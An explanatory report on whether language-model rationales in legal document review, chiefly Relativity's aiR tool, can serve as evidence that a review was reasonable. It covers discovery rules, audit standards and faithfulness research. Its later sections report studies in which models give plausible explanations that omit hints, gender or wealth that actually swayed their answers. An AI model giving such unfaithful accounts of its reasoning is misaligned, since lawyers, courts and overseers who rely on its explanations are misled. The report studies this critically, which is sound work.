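# Model-written reasons for document review decisions as audit evidence

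## What an AI document review has to prove

Document review is the stage of a lawsuit in which one side goes through its own emails, contracts and other files to decide which ones it must hand over to the other side. For most of the history of American litigation, lawyers did this by reading. Some now give much of the work to a large language model, the software behind modern chatbots. The model compares one document at a time with a written description of what the other side has asked for, then returns a decision (the call) and a few sentences explaining it (the rationale). A review of a million documents can therefore produce a million short, fluent rationales. Whether they help defend the review when someone doubts it depends on what the doubt is about and what the law requires the reviewing side to show.

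### Discovery, responsiveness and privilege

Discovery is the part of a lawsuit, before trial, in which each party can demand information from the other. In draft amendments, the federal Advisory Committee on Civil Rules described its purpose as making relevant information available to the litigants (Mansfield, 1982). Parties usually seek documents through a request for production under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The requesting party lists what it wants, for instance all documents about failures of a certain pump seal, and the producing party searches its own files for them. Under the 2015 wording of Rule 26, reprinted by the e-discovery organization EDRM in *Rule 26*, the material must be unprivileged, relevant to a claim or defense, and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors such as the amount of money at stake and each side's resources.

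The producing party holds the documents, decides which are relevant, and hands over only those. The requesting party usually does not see the rest, so it cannot check whether anything important was left out.

Reviewers make two main decisions about a document, whether it is responsive and whether it is privileged. A document is responsive if it falls within the scope of the request. An engineer's email about a leaking seal is responsive to the request above, but her lunch invitation is not. A document is privileged if the law protects it from disclosure, chiefly because it is a confidential communication made to get or give legal advice, or work product, which is material that a party or its lawyer prepared for litigation. A document can be both. If the engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the leaks create legal liability, the email is responsive because it is about seal failures,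 but the company can withhold it as privileged. Missing a responsive document deprives the requesting party of evidence, while missing a privileged one reveals the producing party's legal advice to its opponent.

### From reading everything to written instructions

In the paper era, law firms staffed large cases with tiers of reviewers. Butler recounts in *When tools aren't enough* that junior reviewers made the first relevance calls, while more experienced attorneys handled privilege and quality control. Keyword search arrived with electronic discovery in the early 2000s. It reduced the number of documents people had to read, but it left out any that didn't match the search terms. In Butler's example, a search for "ice cream" misses a document about gelato.

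People still read what was left, one document after another, which the trade calls linear review. Parties rarely questioned this, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), because every lawyer knew from experience what it involved. They think the opacity of the newer tools is what sped up the demand for proof. (Three of the article's five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software, and much of the article is advice on how to defend a review that uses software of this kind.)

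These tools began with technology-assisted review, or TAR, which spread in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Lawyers code some documents as responsive or not, and the software learns which features of language go with each label and predicts the label for documents that nobody has read. In TAR 1, the lawyers also code a separate control set, which the software does not train on. They compare its predictions on the control set with their own coding and add training documents until the match is good enough. Training then stops, the software scores the whole collection, and people review only the documents above a cut-off. TAR 2, or continuous learning, has no separate stages. The software keeps retraining on reviewers' decisions as they read, so it can keep moving the documents most likely to be responsive to the front of the queue. Review continues until few responsive documents turn up.

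Butler dates the arrival of language models in this workflow to about 2022. With these models, lawyers write instructions instead of supplying examples. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the first commercial versions as TAR 1 with a different underlying model: the lawyers draft a description of what is responsive, the model applies it to a control set, people code the same documents without seeing the model's decisions, and the lawyers reword the description until the two sets of decisions match. In one such product, Relativity's *aiR for Review*, the model receives each document separately with the instructions and does not learn from earlier documents.

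Under TAR, the lawyers' judgment enters the software through many separate coding decisions, and a stray mistake in one of them might not matter much. With a language model, it enters through the wording of the instructions, and a badly worded sentence can affect every document in the collection. A TAR tool typically gives each document a score, for instance from 1 to 100, which doesn't explain the decision. A language model can produce an explanation and support it with citations (passages that the tool quotes from the document).

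### What the lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 26(g), a producing party must make a reasonable inquiry, but it does not have to prove that it found everything. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires at least one attorney of record to sign each response to a discovery request. By signing, the attorney certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome given the needs of the case, the amount in controversy and the importance of the issues.

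The words "complete and correct" appear in the rule, but they apply to disclosures, the information each party must provide without waiting for a request. Some plaintiffs' lawyers have tried to extend those words to document productions. McConnell (2019) rejects that reading on a blog about the defense of drug and device makers. The blog is partisan on this question, but the wording of the rule supports McConnell's position.

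The signature is still more than a formality. Mansfield's committee wanted each attorney to "stop and think" before signing, and its note expressly included responses to production requests in what an attorney certifies. *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, a page by the law firm Carlton Fields, quotes another line of the note, under which the attorney certifies having "made a reasonable effort to assure that the client had provided" the responsive documents available to the client. The court must impose a sanction if a certification violates the rule without substantial justification, and the sanction may include the expenses that the violation caused.

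The parties therefore argue about whether the effort was reasonable. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a review complete when the producing party can credibly stop. Completeness cannot require finding every responsive document, because no process, human or machine, will do that.

To argue about how good a review was, lawyers have borrowed a small vocabulary from the study of search engines and databases:

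- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found.
- Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are responsive.
- The null set, which Ahmadia and colleagues call the discard set, is everything that the review marked not responsive.
- Elusion is the share of the null set that is in fact responsive.

Rule 26(g) contains none of these terms and sets no minimum for them. Reviewers estimate the figures by coding random samples. A low elusion figure does not by itself mean high recall.

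### A yardstick from auditing

Auditors have detailed standards for judging whether information is good enough to support a conclusion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American public companies. Its *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, whether it supports or contradicts management's account. PCAOB wrote AS 1105 for audits of financial statements and of internal controls over financial reporting, and courts do not apply it to document review. This report uses it only as a yardstick, because auditors and people checking a document review face a similar problem. They must assess a large body of records that somebody else produced, and they don't have time to redo all of the work.

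The PCAOB calls the quantity of audit evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. Quality consists of relevance and reliability.

Relevance is how well the evidence fits the particular claim under test. It depends partly on whether the test looks for overstatement or understatement. An auditor who starts from the sales in the ledger and looks for matching invoices may catch invented sales, but will not find a sale that nobody entered. Similarly, someone who reads the documents marked responsive can find ones that do not belong there, but will learn almost nothing about responsive documents in the null set.

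The reliability of evidence depends largely on its source. In general, an auditor can rely more on a knowledgeable source outside the company than on sources inside it, and more on evidence the auditor obtains directly than on evidence obtained indirectly. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Answers from company personnel to an auditor's questions are not enough by themselves to support a conclusion that a control works.

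A model's rationale comes from the system whose work is in question. Auditors are wary of answers from inside a company for the same reason, though the comparison is limited because a language model is not an employee. If nobody has established that the rationales are reliable, a hundred thousand of them are not much better than ten.

### Four claims that a rationale might support

Since relevance depends on the claim, it matters a good deal which claim a party has in mind when it points to the model's rationales. There are at least four, and they are easy to run together:

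- this call is correct;
- the model made this call for the stated reason;
- the review as a whole found enough;
- people supervised the process.

Checking whether a call is correct means comparing one document with one request. If the rationale for an email mentions a paragraph on leaking seals, a lawyer can open the email, find the paragraph and agree with the call. The rationale helps the lawyer find the passage, but the email is the evidence. A rationale is less useful for a call of not responsive, because there is often no passage to cite and the lawyer has to read the whole document to be sure. Ahmadia and colleagues still recommend checking rationales periodically, because one that rests on wrong facts or bad reasoning is a sign of trouble even when the call is right.

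Reading an email cannot show whether the model made its call for the stated reason, because that depends on how the software reached the call. The answer matters most for the documents that nobody opens. Suppose a lawyer reads fifty rationales and approves of the reasoning in all of them. The lawyer has some reason to expect sensible calls on similar documents if that reasoning produced the calls, but otherwise has learned little about the remaining documents.

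Showing that the review found enough relevant documents requires evidence about the whole collection, especially the null set. Each rationale concerns a single document, so even a large number of them can't provide an estimate of recall unless people check the calls on a random sample. Rationales that a party selects because they read well are no substitute for that check. Similarly, under AS 1105, auditors may test items they chose for a particular characteristic, but they may not project the results onto the entire population.

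The claim that people supervised the process is about what the lawyers did, and it comes closest to the concern of Rule 26(g), which is the inquiry a lawyer makes before signing. A stored rationale is evidence that the software generated some text, but not that anyone read it, disagreed with it, or reworded the instructions because of it. For that, a court or an opponent would need records of what people did.

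### Plausible and faithful rationales

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a model's explanation as plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Later work has largely kept these definitions. Neither property guarantees the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer was correct.

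In an invented example, a company faces a lawsuit over its pump seals, and the other side has requested all documents about seal failures. The review instructions mention, as background, that an engineer named Dana Ruiz ran the seal tests. In one email, Ruiz reports that a seal leaked under pressure in March. The model marks the email responsive, with the rationale that it reports a seal leak during testing. The call is correct, and any lawyer would accept the rationale. But suppose the model made the call because of Ruiz's name, and would have marked the email responsive even without the sentence about the leak. Then the rationale is not faithful, even though it describes the email accurately, and nobody could tell by comparing the two. The problem would show up when a technician whose name is not in the instructions reports the same leak and the model puts his email in the null set.

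The model gave a good argument for its call on Ruiz's email, which is different from explaining how it reached that call. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the model's decision-making process and should not be confused with sound argumentation for solving the task. A sound argument is all a lawyer needs to support the claim that a call is correct, but it becomes a problem when someone treats it as information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences follow. A single email usually matters less than a prediction about a defendant, but a lawyer who trusts a convincing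 rationale in this way misunderstands the model in the same way.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) repeats an earlier concession that the field has no consistent and formal definition of faithfulness, but treats the existing definition as good enough to work with. A lawyer can judge a rationale's plausibility by reading it, but researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A rationale could therefore pass one test and fail another.

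## How a review tool produces a call and its written reason

Dana Ruiz's email about the leaking seal is a useful example to follow through a review tool because it is short and the right call on it is obvious. Suppose the whole message reads: "Seal 14 leaked at 40 bar in the March pressure run. The rig may have been clamped wrong, so I want to repeat the test." The tool is aiR for Review, which Relativity's newer help pages call aiR Review.

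### What goes in

The software sends the email's extracted text (the plain words it has pulled from the file) and the lawyers' review instructions to a language model running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Relativity can add its own instructions, which it changes from time to time, so the lawyers may not have written all the instructions the model receives.

In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues describe an early prototype that they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and tried in a live lawsuit. They used a fixed template that combined directions to the model with parts of the guidance senior lawyers had written for human reviewers: the definition of responsive, the important names and terms, and the list of issues in the case. They left out the guidance on privilege and on blacking out personal information because they thought irrelevant material would probably make the model's assessments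 worse.

Reviewing one document at a time works for Ruiz's email, which contains everything the model needs, but less well for a colleague's separate message that says only "Mine did the same thing yesterday". Omrani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only when a document's own content is enough to determine whether it is responsive, and they leave other documents to a separate process. The model could wrongly call the colleague's message non-responsive and still justify the call sensibly by saying that the message mentions no seal.

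### What comes out

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* describes five main output fields. The right-hand column below shows what they might contain for Ruiz's email.

| Field | What it holds | Invented output |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The label the tool thinks should apply | Relevant |
| Score | A number from 0 to 4 for the strength of the match, or -1 for an error | 3 |
| Rationale | An explanation of the score and prediction | The email reports that a pump seal leaked during a pressure test, which falls within the request for documents about seal failures. |
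| Consideration | An argument against the prediction, such as an assumption or a missing fact that could reverse it | If a badly clamped rig caused the leak, the email may concern test equipment and not a seal failure. |
| Citation | Up to five supporting passages from the document | "Seal 14 leaked at 40 bar" |

A score of 4 means highly relevant, 3 relevant, 2 borderline and 1 not relevant. These are ranks, not probabilities, so a 3 does not mean 75% confidence.

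The tool asks the model to argue against its own call, so the consideration can contain a counterargument even when the call is easy. Readers can easily mistake this for a sign of doubt. The counterargument can still be useful. For example, a lawyer who reads the one in the table might notice that the instructions don't explain how to treat leaks caused by faulty test equipment, and add a sentence about them.

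The tool can also generate a topic and a short summary of the email. Neither depends on the review instructions, so a lawyer can't use them to learn why the model made its call.

The tool stores its predictions in its own fields and does not code the document. The predictions become the review team's decisions only when someone copies them across, which a team can do in bulk.

Some review software, such as Prioritized Review in Relativity's Review Center, produces no written reason. Prioritized Review uses a classifier that works like TAR 2. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that some vendors also build predictive classifiers for privilege, which may cost less than aiR on large document sets but do not give a detailed rationale for each document. A lawyer who doubts a classifier's prediction has to go straight to the document. With aiR, the lawyer can read a paragraph first, and how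 much they can learn about the call from it depends partly on when the model wrote it.

### Which came first, the reason or the score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, then the model calculates again.

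Suppose the model writes "the email reports a seal leak" and then the score. The model calculates the score from input that now includes that sentence, so a different sentence might have led to a different score. If the model writes the score first, the explanation plays no part in the call, though it may still describe the email accurately and even mention the feature that mattered.

When the model writes its reason before its call, the reason can affect the call but does not necessarily do so. The model has already processed the email and the instructions before it starts the reason, and it may be likely to output a 3 whatever the reason says. Finding out whether this has happened requires experiments.

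In the GPT-4 prototype, Omrani and colleagues instructed the model to pick out citations, then explain its reasoning for and against responsiveness, and finally give a score. They wanted the model to work through the evidence before scoring, and they also wanted to give users grounds for trusting the result.

Traylor and Weldon (2024) describe a similar sequence for aiR for Review in the magazine of the legal technology association ILTA. (Traylor is a director at Relativity.) They say the model must give a citation, then a rationale and then considerations, each building on the one before, and they conclude that the AI is no longer a black box. But they do not say where the prediction comes in that sequence, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the explanation could have influenced the call.

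Relativity's help pages leave this unclear for the current product. An older Relativity overview lists the results as citations, rationale, considerations and recommendation, which matches the prototype. The newer page on analyzing results starts with the prediction and the score. According to Relativity's *aiR for Review Analysis*, the reviewer's screen shows the prediction above the rationale and the citation last.

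None of these lists is good evidence of the order in which the model writes the fields. The prototype returned its answers as structured data with labelled fields, which software can display in any order. Relativity plausibly kept the prototype's order, since there was a good reason for it, but this is a guess because the prototype dates from 2024 and the company has changed models since then.

### Reasoning that stays off the screen

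Before they answer, some newer models generate working text in which they try out interpretations and sometimes reverse an earlier conclusion. The company that runs the model may hide this text or return only a summary. The review team could therefore see a two-sentence rationale without seeing the several hundred words of working text that came before it.

As of September 2026, Relativity lists five models behind its aiR products. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini answer directly. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can reason before answering, and developers can adjust how much they reason. The list covers the whole product family and does not specify which model or models handle document review. It also does not mention hidden reasoning or whether anyone keeps it.

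If aiR Review does use hidden reasoning, the order of the visible fields matters much less. The model could settle on a 3 in its working text and then write the citation, the rationale and the score, in that order, as a tidy presentation of a decision it had already reached. The rationale might be a fair summary of the working, but a lawyer who has only the rationale cannot check. (The working text would not be a guaranteed record of the model's decision process either.)

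Relativity promises in its marketing that the rationale field gives project attorneys "immediate insight" into why the tool made particular coding decisions. The help pages show only that the tool supplies an explanation for a call, not how that explanation relates to the process that produced the call.

### What the citation check proves

When the model returns its answer, Relativity automatically checks only the citations. It compares each one with the text sent to the model, looking for citations that don't appear anywhere in the document or that come from other text the model received, such as the review instructions.

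In the pump case, the instructions mention that Dana Ruiz ran the seal tests. If the model quoted that line as though it came from her email, the software should flag it, replace the document's score, whatever it was, with -1, and show an error message about ungrounded citations. The team can run the document again, and Relativity recommends that a person review it if the error persists. Until then the document has no usable call. A team that sorts its documents by score has to keep documents with a score of -1 out of the null set, because the model may have scored some of them 4 before the replacement.

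A flag does not prove that the model invented anything. Relativity says formatting is the usual cause, and that spreadsheets and PDF forms are especially likely to cause false flags. It calls truly ungrounded citations "extremely rare" but gives no rate.

When a citation passes the check, the quoted words are in the document. Omrani and colleagues listed citations to nonexistent passages among the main risks of their prototype and suggested outside validation as a remedy. The check is more reliable than the model's own assurance would be because it compares the citation with the actual text.

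But the check covers only the citation. The same researchers warned about reasoning that rests on invented facts, which comparing quotations won't catch. The model could cite "Seal 14 leaked at 40 bar" correctly, then add in its rationale the invented detail that the leak happened at a customer's plant. The check can also miss a misleading quotation. If another email read "Nobody has shown that Seal 14 leaked", the citation "Seal 14 leaked" would pass.

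The check also can't show that the quoted words caused the call. Suppose again that the model marked Ruiz's email responsive because of her name. If it were then asked for a supporting passage, it would very likely quote the sentence about the leak, since that is the obvious choice. The citation would pass the check, just as it would if the leak had been the reason for the call.

The software also returns an error when a borderline or relevant document has no citation. Documents that fail either check lose their scores, so nearly all the documents that still have a score of 2 or more should have citations that passed. A party's statement that every document its tool marked responsive has a verified citation therefore mostly describes how the checks work, which limits its value as evidence about the whole review. The number of documents that failed the checks would be more informative.

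### Documents marked not relevant

A document that the tool marks not relevant usually has no citation, but Relativity makes an exception when a quotation helps explain the call. In its example, a tool looking for requests to change the venue of a case might cite an email ending "Hang on, gotta run, more later", even though it does not count this as a real request.

It is less clear whether these documents get a rationale. According to the start of the page on analyzing results, the tool gives a written justification when it predicts that a document is relevant or relates to an issue. Further down, the page describes the rationale as part of the analysis of a document, without limiting it to relevant ones. Relativity says in its marketing that the tool offers rationales, considerations, citations and scores "for each prediction", which is too broad at least for citations. The prototype used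 the same prompt for every document, so it requested reasons for and against responsiveness regardless of the score.

These descriptions suggest that not-relevant documents normally get a rationale, though the help pages don't state this explicitly. A review team can check this in its own project by opening the rationale field for a few documents with a score of 1. The tool returns no results for documents with a score of -1.

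Even when the tool gives a reason for marking a document not relevant, it usually includes no citation for the software to check. The automatic check therefore mostly covers documents marked relevant, which people are likely to open anyway. It offers little protection in the null set, the documents marked not relevant, where a relevant document the tool missed may stay unread.

### Running the same email twice

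If the team runs Ruiz's email again with the same instructions, the score may change. Relativity says that results can vary between runs, typically by one level, and that a jump from 4 to 1 is rare.

A one-level change in score can reverse the call. Relativity's example of a small shift is from 1 (not relevant) to 2 (borderline). If a team counts scores of 2 and above as responsive, as Omrani and colleagues did, that shift moves the document from the null set into the responsive set. Relativity does not publish how often this happens. If it happened to one document in a thousand, a thousand calls in a million-document review would depend on which run the team kept.

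The variation isn't unique to Relativity. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues observe in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* that people who use models on a provider's servers commonly get different outputs from identical inputs, even with settings that should prevent this. Future AGI, an AI software vendor, gives part of the explanation. Computer chips add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can slightly change the total. The order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. When two possible tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. This would probably affect documents on the border between 1 and 2 more than clear cases like Ruiz's email.

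Each rationale therefore applies only to the run that produced it. If an opponent questions a call six months later, the team cannot recover the original rationale by running the document through the tool again. The tool will make a new call and write a new rationale, which may give different reasons even if the call is the same.

The lawyers may also have reworded their instructions in the meantime. The tool keeps results from different versions of the prompt criteria. According to Relativity's *Prompt criteria versioning*, a user who opens a document from outside the project dashboard sees the results from the latest version by default. A lawyer could easily mistake a rationale from version 2 for the explanation of a call the team adopted from version 1.

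Relativity also changes the models its tools use. In mid-2025, it listed a single model, GPT-4o, for aiR for Review in every region. The September 2026 list for its aiR products has five models. Relativity says it tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o before moving to them and found that they would give more precise results. A change of model may well be an improvement, but the rationales from before and after it come from different systems. Relativity warns customers that an update can change the outputs even when the prompt criteria stay the same, and says it announces updates in release notes and similar notices.

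Sometimes an update changes what a field means. Before version 2026-04-14 of the tool, a score of 0 meant junk, such as an empty document, a system file or a string of random characters. Since that version, Relativity has used 0 both for documents with no useful information and for documents the model considers highly not relevant. A 0 from March 2026 therefore means the document had nothing useful to read, while a 0 from May may be the model's judgment about a readable email. The tool's jobs list shows which version produced a result. A team that used to leave the zeros out when it sampled the null set, because empty files don't need checking, would now be leaving out real calls, some of which could be wrong.

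## Whether the written reason reflects what drove the output

Researchers would test whether the leak or Dana Ruiz's name led to the decision on her email by changing something, running the model again, and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation suggests it should. Some researchers change the input, some alter the explanation, and others test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

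### Hints that go unmentioned

A 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues used tasks designed to make language models rely on a bias, and the models wrote explanations that concealed it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as one of the first to document this problem. A slide in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) shows how such a test works. A model is asked "3! equals what?" and chooses between 3 and 6. In a second version, the question adds that the suggested answer is 3. If the model switches from 6 to 3 and its explanation doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation has left out what changed the answer.

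Chen and colleagues applied the same idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which write out working before they answer. Their measure is the reveal rate:

reveal rate = answers that the hint changed and whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

In a hypothetical review of 1,000 emails, someone adds the line "Senior counsel thinks this one is responsive" to each email. The line changes 80 calls, and 12 of the rationales for those calls mention counsel's view, so the reveal rate is 12/80, or 15%. Dividing by all 1,000 emails would give a misleading 1.2%, because the other 920 rationales had no change to explain. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that Chen's team found low reveal rates even where the hints clearly influenced the answers.

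The denominator of the reveal rate, the number of calls the hint changed, is hard to determine. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that faithfulness tests overlook the variation between runs, and that removing a comma can unexpectedly change an answer. If 30 of the 80 calls would have changed on a second run anyway, the hint changed only 50. The reveal rate would then be 24%, assuming all 12 admissions came from those 50.

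A low reveal rate is good evidence that explanations omit things, but a high rate is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test covers only the planted hint. For example, a model could mention counsel's view every time and never mention Ruiz's name, even if the name also affected its decisions.

Hint tests also work less well as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves few changed answers to study. When a model ignores a hint, the result is evidence of its robustness but not of whether its explanations are faithful. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company says that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

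### Tampering with the explanation

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, or corrupted it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the model gives the same answer without most of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test on finished explanations. The test minimally edits the model's explanation to support a different answer, then gives the model the original question and the edited explanation in a fresh session. For Ruiz's email, the edited explanation might read "The email reports a fault in the test rig, which falls outside the request". If the model then marks the email not responsive, its decision is at least consistent with the explanation it read.

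This is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that follows whatever text it is given would do well on the test even if its original explanation had not affected its original answer. If a review tool writes the score before the rationale, the rationale cannot have influenced the score, even if the score changes when researchers feed an edited rationale back in.

### Which details move the answer

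Matton and colleagues changed details that were already part of the question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It picked the woman 74% of the time over 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations in both versions cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

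The full method turns this comparison into a score. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the separate details in a question and rewrites the question with one detail removed or replaced. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each detail:

- Its causal effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when the detail changes. For a question x, a detail C and an answer Y, this is the average of D_KL(P(Y | x with C changed) ‖ P(Y | x)) over the changed versions. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.
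- Its explanation-implied effect, which is how often the explanations name the detail as an influence, averaged over the original and changed versions.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the details. It approaches 1 when the explanations mostly name the details that matter most, and falls below 0 when they tend to name the ones that matter less. For Ruiz's email, the details might be the leak, the pressure, the clamping and her name. If replacing her name often changed the decision but the explanations never mentioned her name, the score would fall.

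Each question has only a few details, so the correlation for a single question is unreliable. The researchers used a statistical model that pools information across questions. They tested 30 questions from a benchmark on social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The scores below have 90% credible intervals, which are ranges with a 90% probability of containing the true value under the statistical model.

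| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models means little. A score of 0.56 doesn't mean that 56% of the explanations were faithful. All three models are old, though GPT-4o is still on Relativity's list.

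One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), and never their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). On a medical question about a cheerleader who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any detail (0.32).

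In both examples, the explanations cite details that would sound like good reasons to a reader of the question. If review tools behave the same way, their rationales will tend to cite the leak whether or not it produced the decision. But 30 questions per task is a small sample, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o made some mistakes when it rewrote the questions. Their method can also fail when details are correlated, which would be common in a review. For example, the engineer who ran the seal tests probably wrote most of the emails about seals.

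*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests whether the three features that a model ranks highest in its explanation are necessary and whether they are sufficient. A feature is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the answer while other things change. Higher-ranked features scored higher, so the models' rankings carried some information about what mattered. The necessity scores also depended on how drastically the researchers altered the feature.

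The distinction matters when more than one feature of a document supports the call. Suppose that either Ruiz's name or the leak would be enough for a responsive call. Removing only one of them would not change the call, because the other remains, so someone who tested only for necessity would conclude that neither mattered.

An explanation that lists every detail in an email will include the one that drove the decision, but it won't help a reader find it. A two-sentence rationale has to leave out most of the email, so it may omit that detail. Comparing two tools by how often their rationales mention an influential detail would therefore partly reward the wordier one. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off between conciseness and completeness across 75 models from 13 families, including how correlation-based faithfulness measures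 account for it.

### Quoted passages

When a model quotes a passage as its reason for a decision, it is still explaining itself, just as it is when it writes a rationale, even though the quoted words come from the document. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl et al. tested this kind of explanation, in which the model picks out the parts of the input that supposedly mattered. The selections were plausible but did not fully and accurately follow the model's decision process. Randl et al. suggest that they are the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

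Researchers can also find influential passages without asking the model, by hiding parts of the text and measuring how the model's confidence changes. If the model remains confident when it is given only the selected passages, those passages are sufficient. If its confidence drops sharply when researchers remove them, they are comprehensive, meaning they include most of what the model relied on.

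In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested two techniques for extracting the passages behind a model's predictions about decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to classify whether the court had found a violation, using 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. One legal expert marked the passages they thought supported the outcome in ten cases, and another judged both those passages and the extracted ones. The extracted passages had strong faithfulness scores but differed substantially from what legal experts considered the reasons for a violation.

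The experiment covered only ten cases, and LEGAL-BERT does not write explanations. Still, the experiment shows that a model can classify legal documents using passages a lawyer would not choose. If a review model does the same, an accurate list of the passages that influenced it might look worse to a lawyer than a list of the passages that should have. A team that picks a tool because its citations look sensible could therefore be choosing plausible explanations over faithful ones.

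### Labels that sway a model judge

*Faithful or Fabricated?* comes closer to document review because it concerns models that read texts, apply written criteria and explain a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases with the same meaning, written by the same language model, and only the labels changed. One summary might be labeled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. In other runs the researchers hid the labels, swapped them, or replaced them with credible but uninformative badges.

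They also compared three ways of asking for a verdict. The simplest prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second told the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third had the model first write notes with quotations, which it could not edit, and then base its scores and verdict on those notes alone.

In one experiment, the researchers had the models give a verdict with swapped labels, then revealed the true ones. The models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases with the simplest prompt, 76% to 82% with the list of criteria, and 5% to 22% with locked notes. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the models were more susceptible to the padding with the list of criteria than with the simplest prompt, and least susceptible with locked notes.

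Asking a review tool's model for reasons before its verdict may not be enough to prevent labels from influencing that verdict. In the second condition, the model also considered the criteria first, and the labels still affected its verdict. Omrani and colleagues asked their GPT-4 prototype for citations before its reasoning and score, which resembles the third condition but lacks the separate locked stage.

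The size of the effect needs some caution. The two summaries were practically equal, so even a weak cue could decide which one a judge preferred. Under the simplest prompt, the models almost never declared a tie. A weak cue might also sway a review model on a borderline document, but probably not on Ruiz's plain report of a leak. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

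In one of their results, the explanation changed even when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, with an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this would make the two explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when both explain the same verdict. The number may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Under either reading, the explanation could change when the verdict did not.

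### True reasons that are incomplete

A rationale can be accurate about the decision and still mislead someone who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars admission. A model explains the denial by citing the assets. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again, and is denied again because of the home.

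In this study, sets of formal rules made the decisions, and 20 language models wrote the explanations after receiving the rules, the request and the outcome. The correct reasons are therefore known exactly, which is almost never true when a model explains its own decision. The default prompt specified two to four sentences for an audit log, so the explanations were about as long as a review tool's rationale.

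Arunkumar V treats each independent reason for a denial as a set of facts. Changing the facts cited in an explanation can reverse the denial only if they include at least one fact from every set. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so changing the facts cited for only one of them cannot reverse the denial. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the denials with several reasons could not be reversed by changing the facts in any single correct reason.

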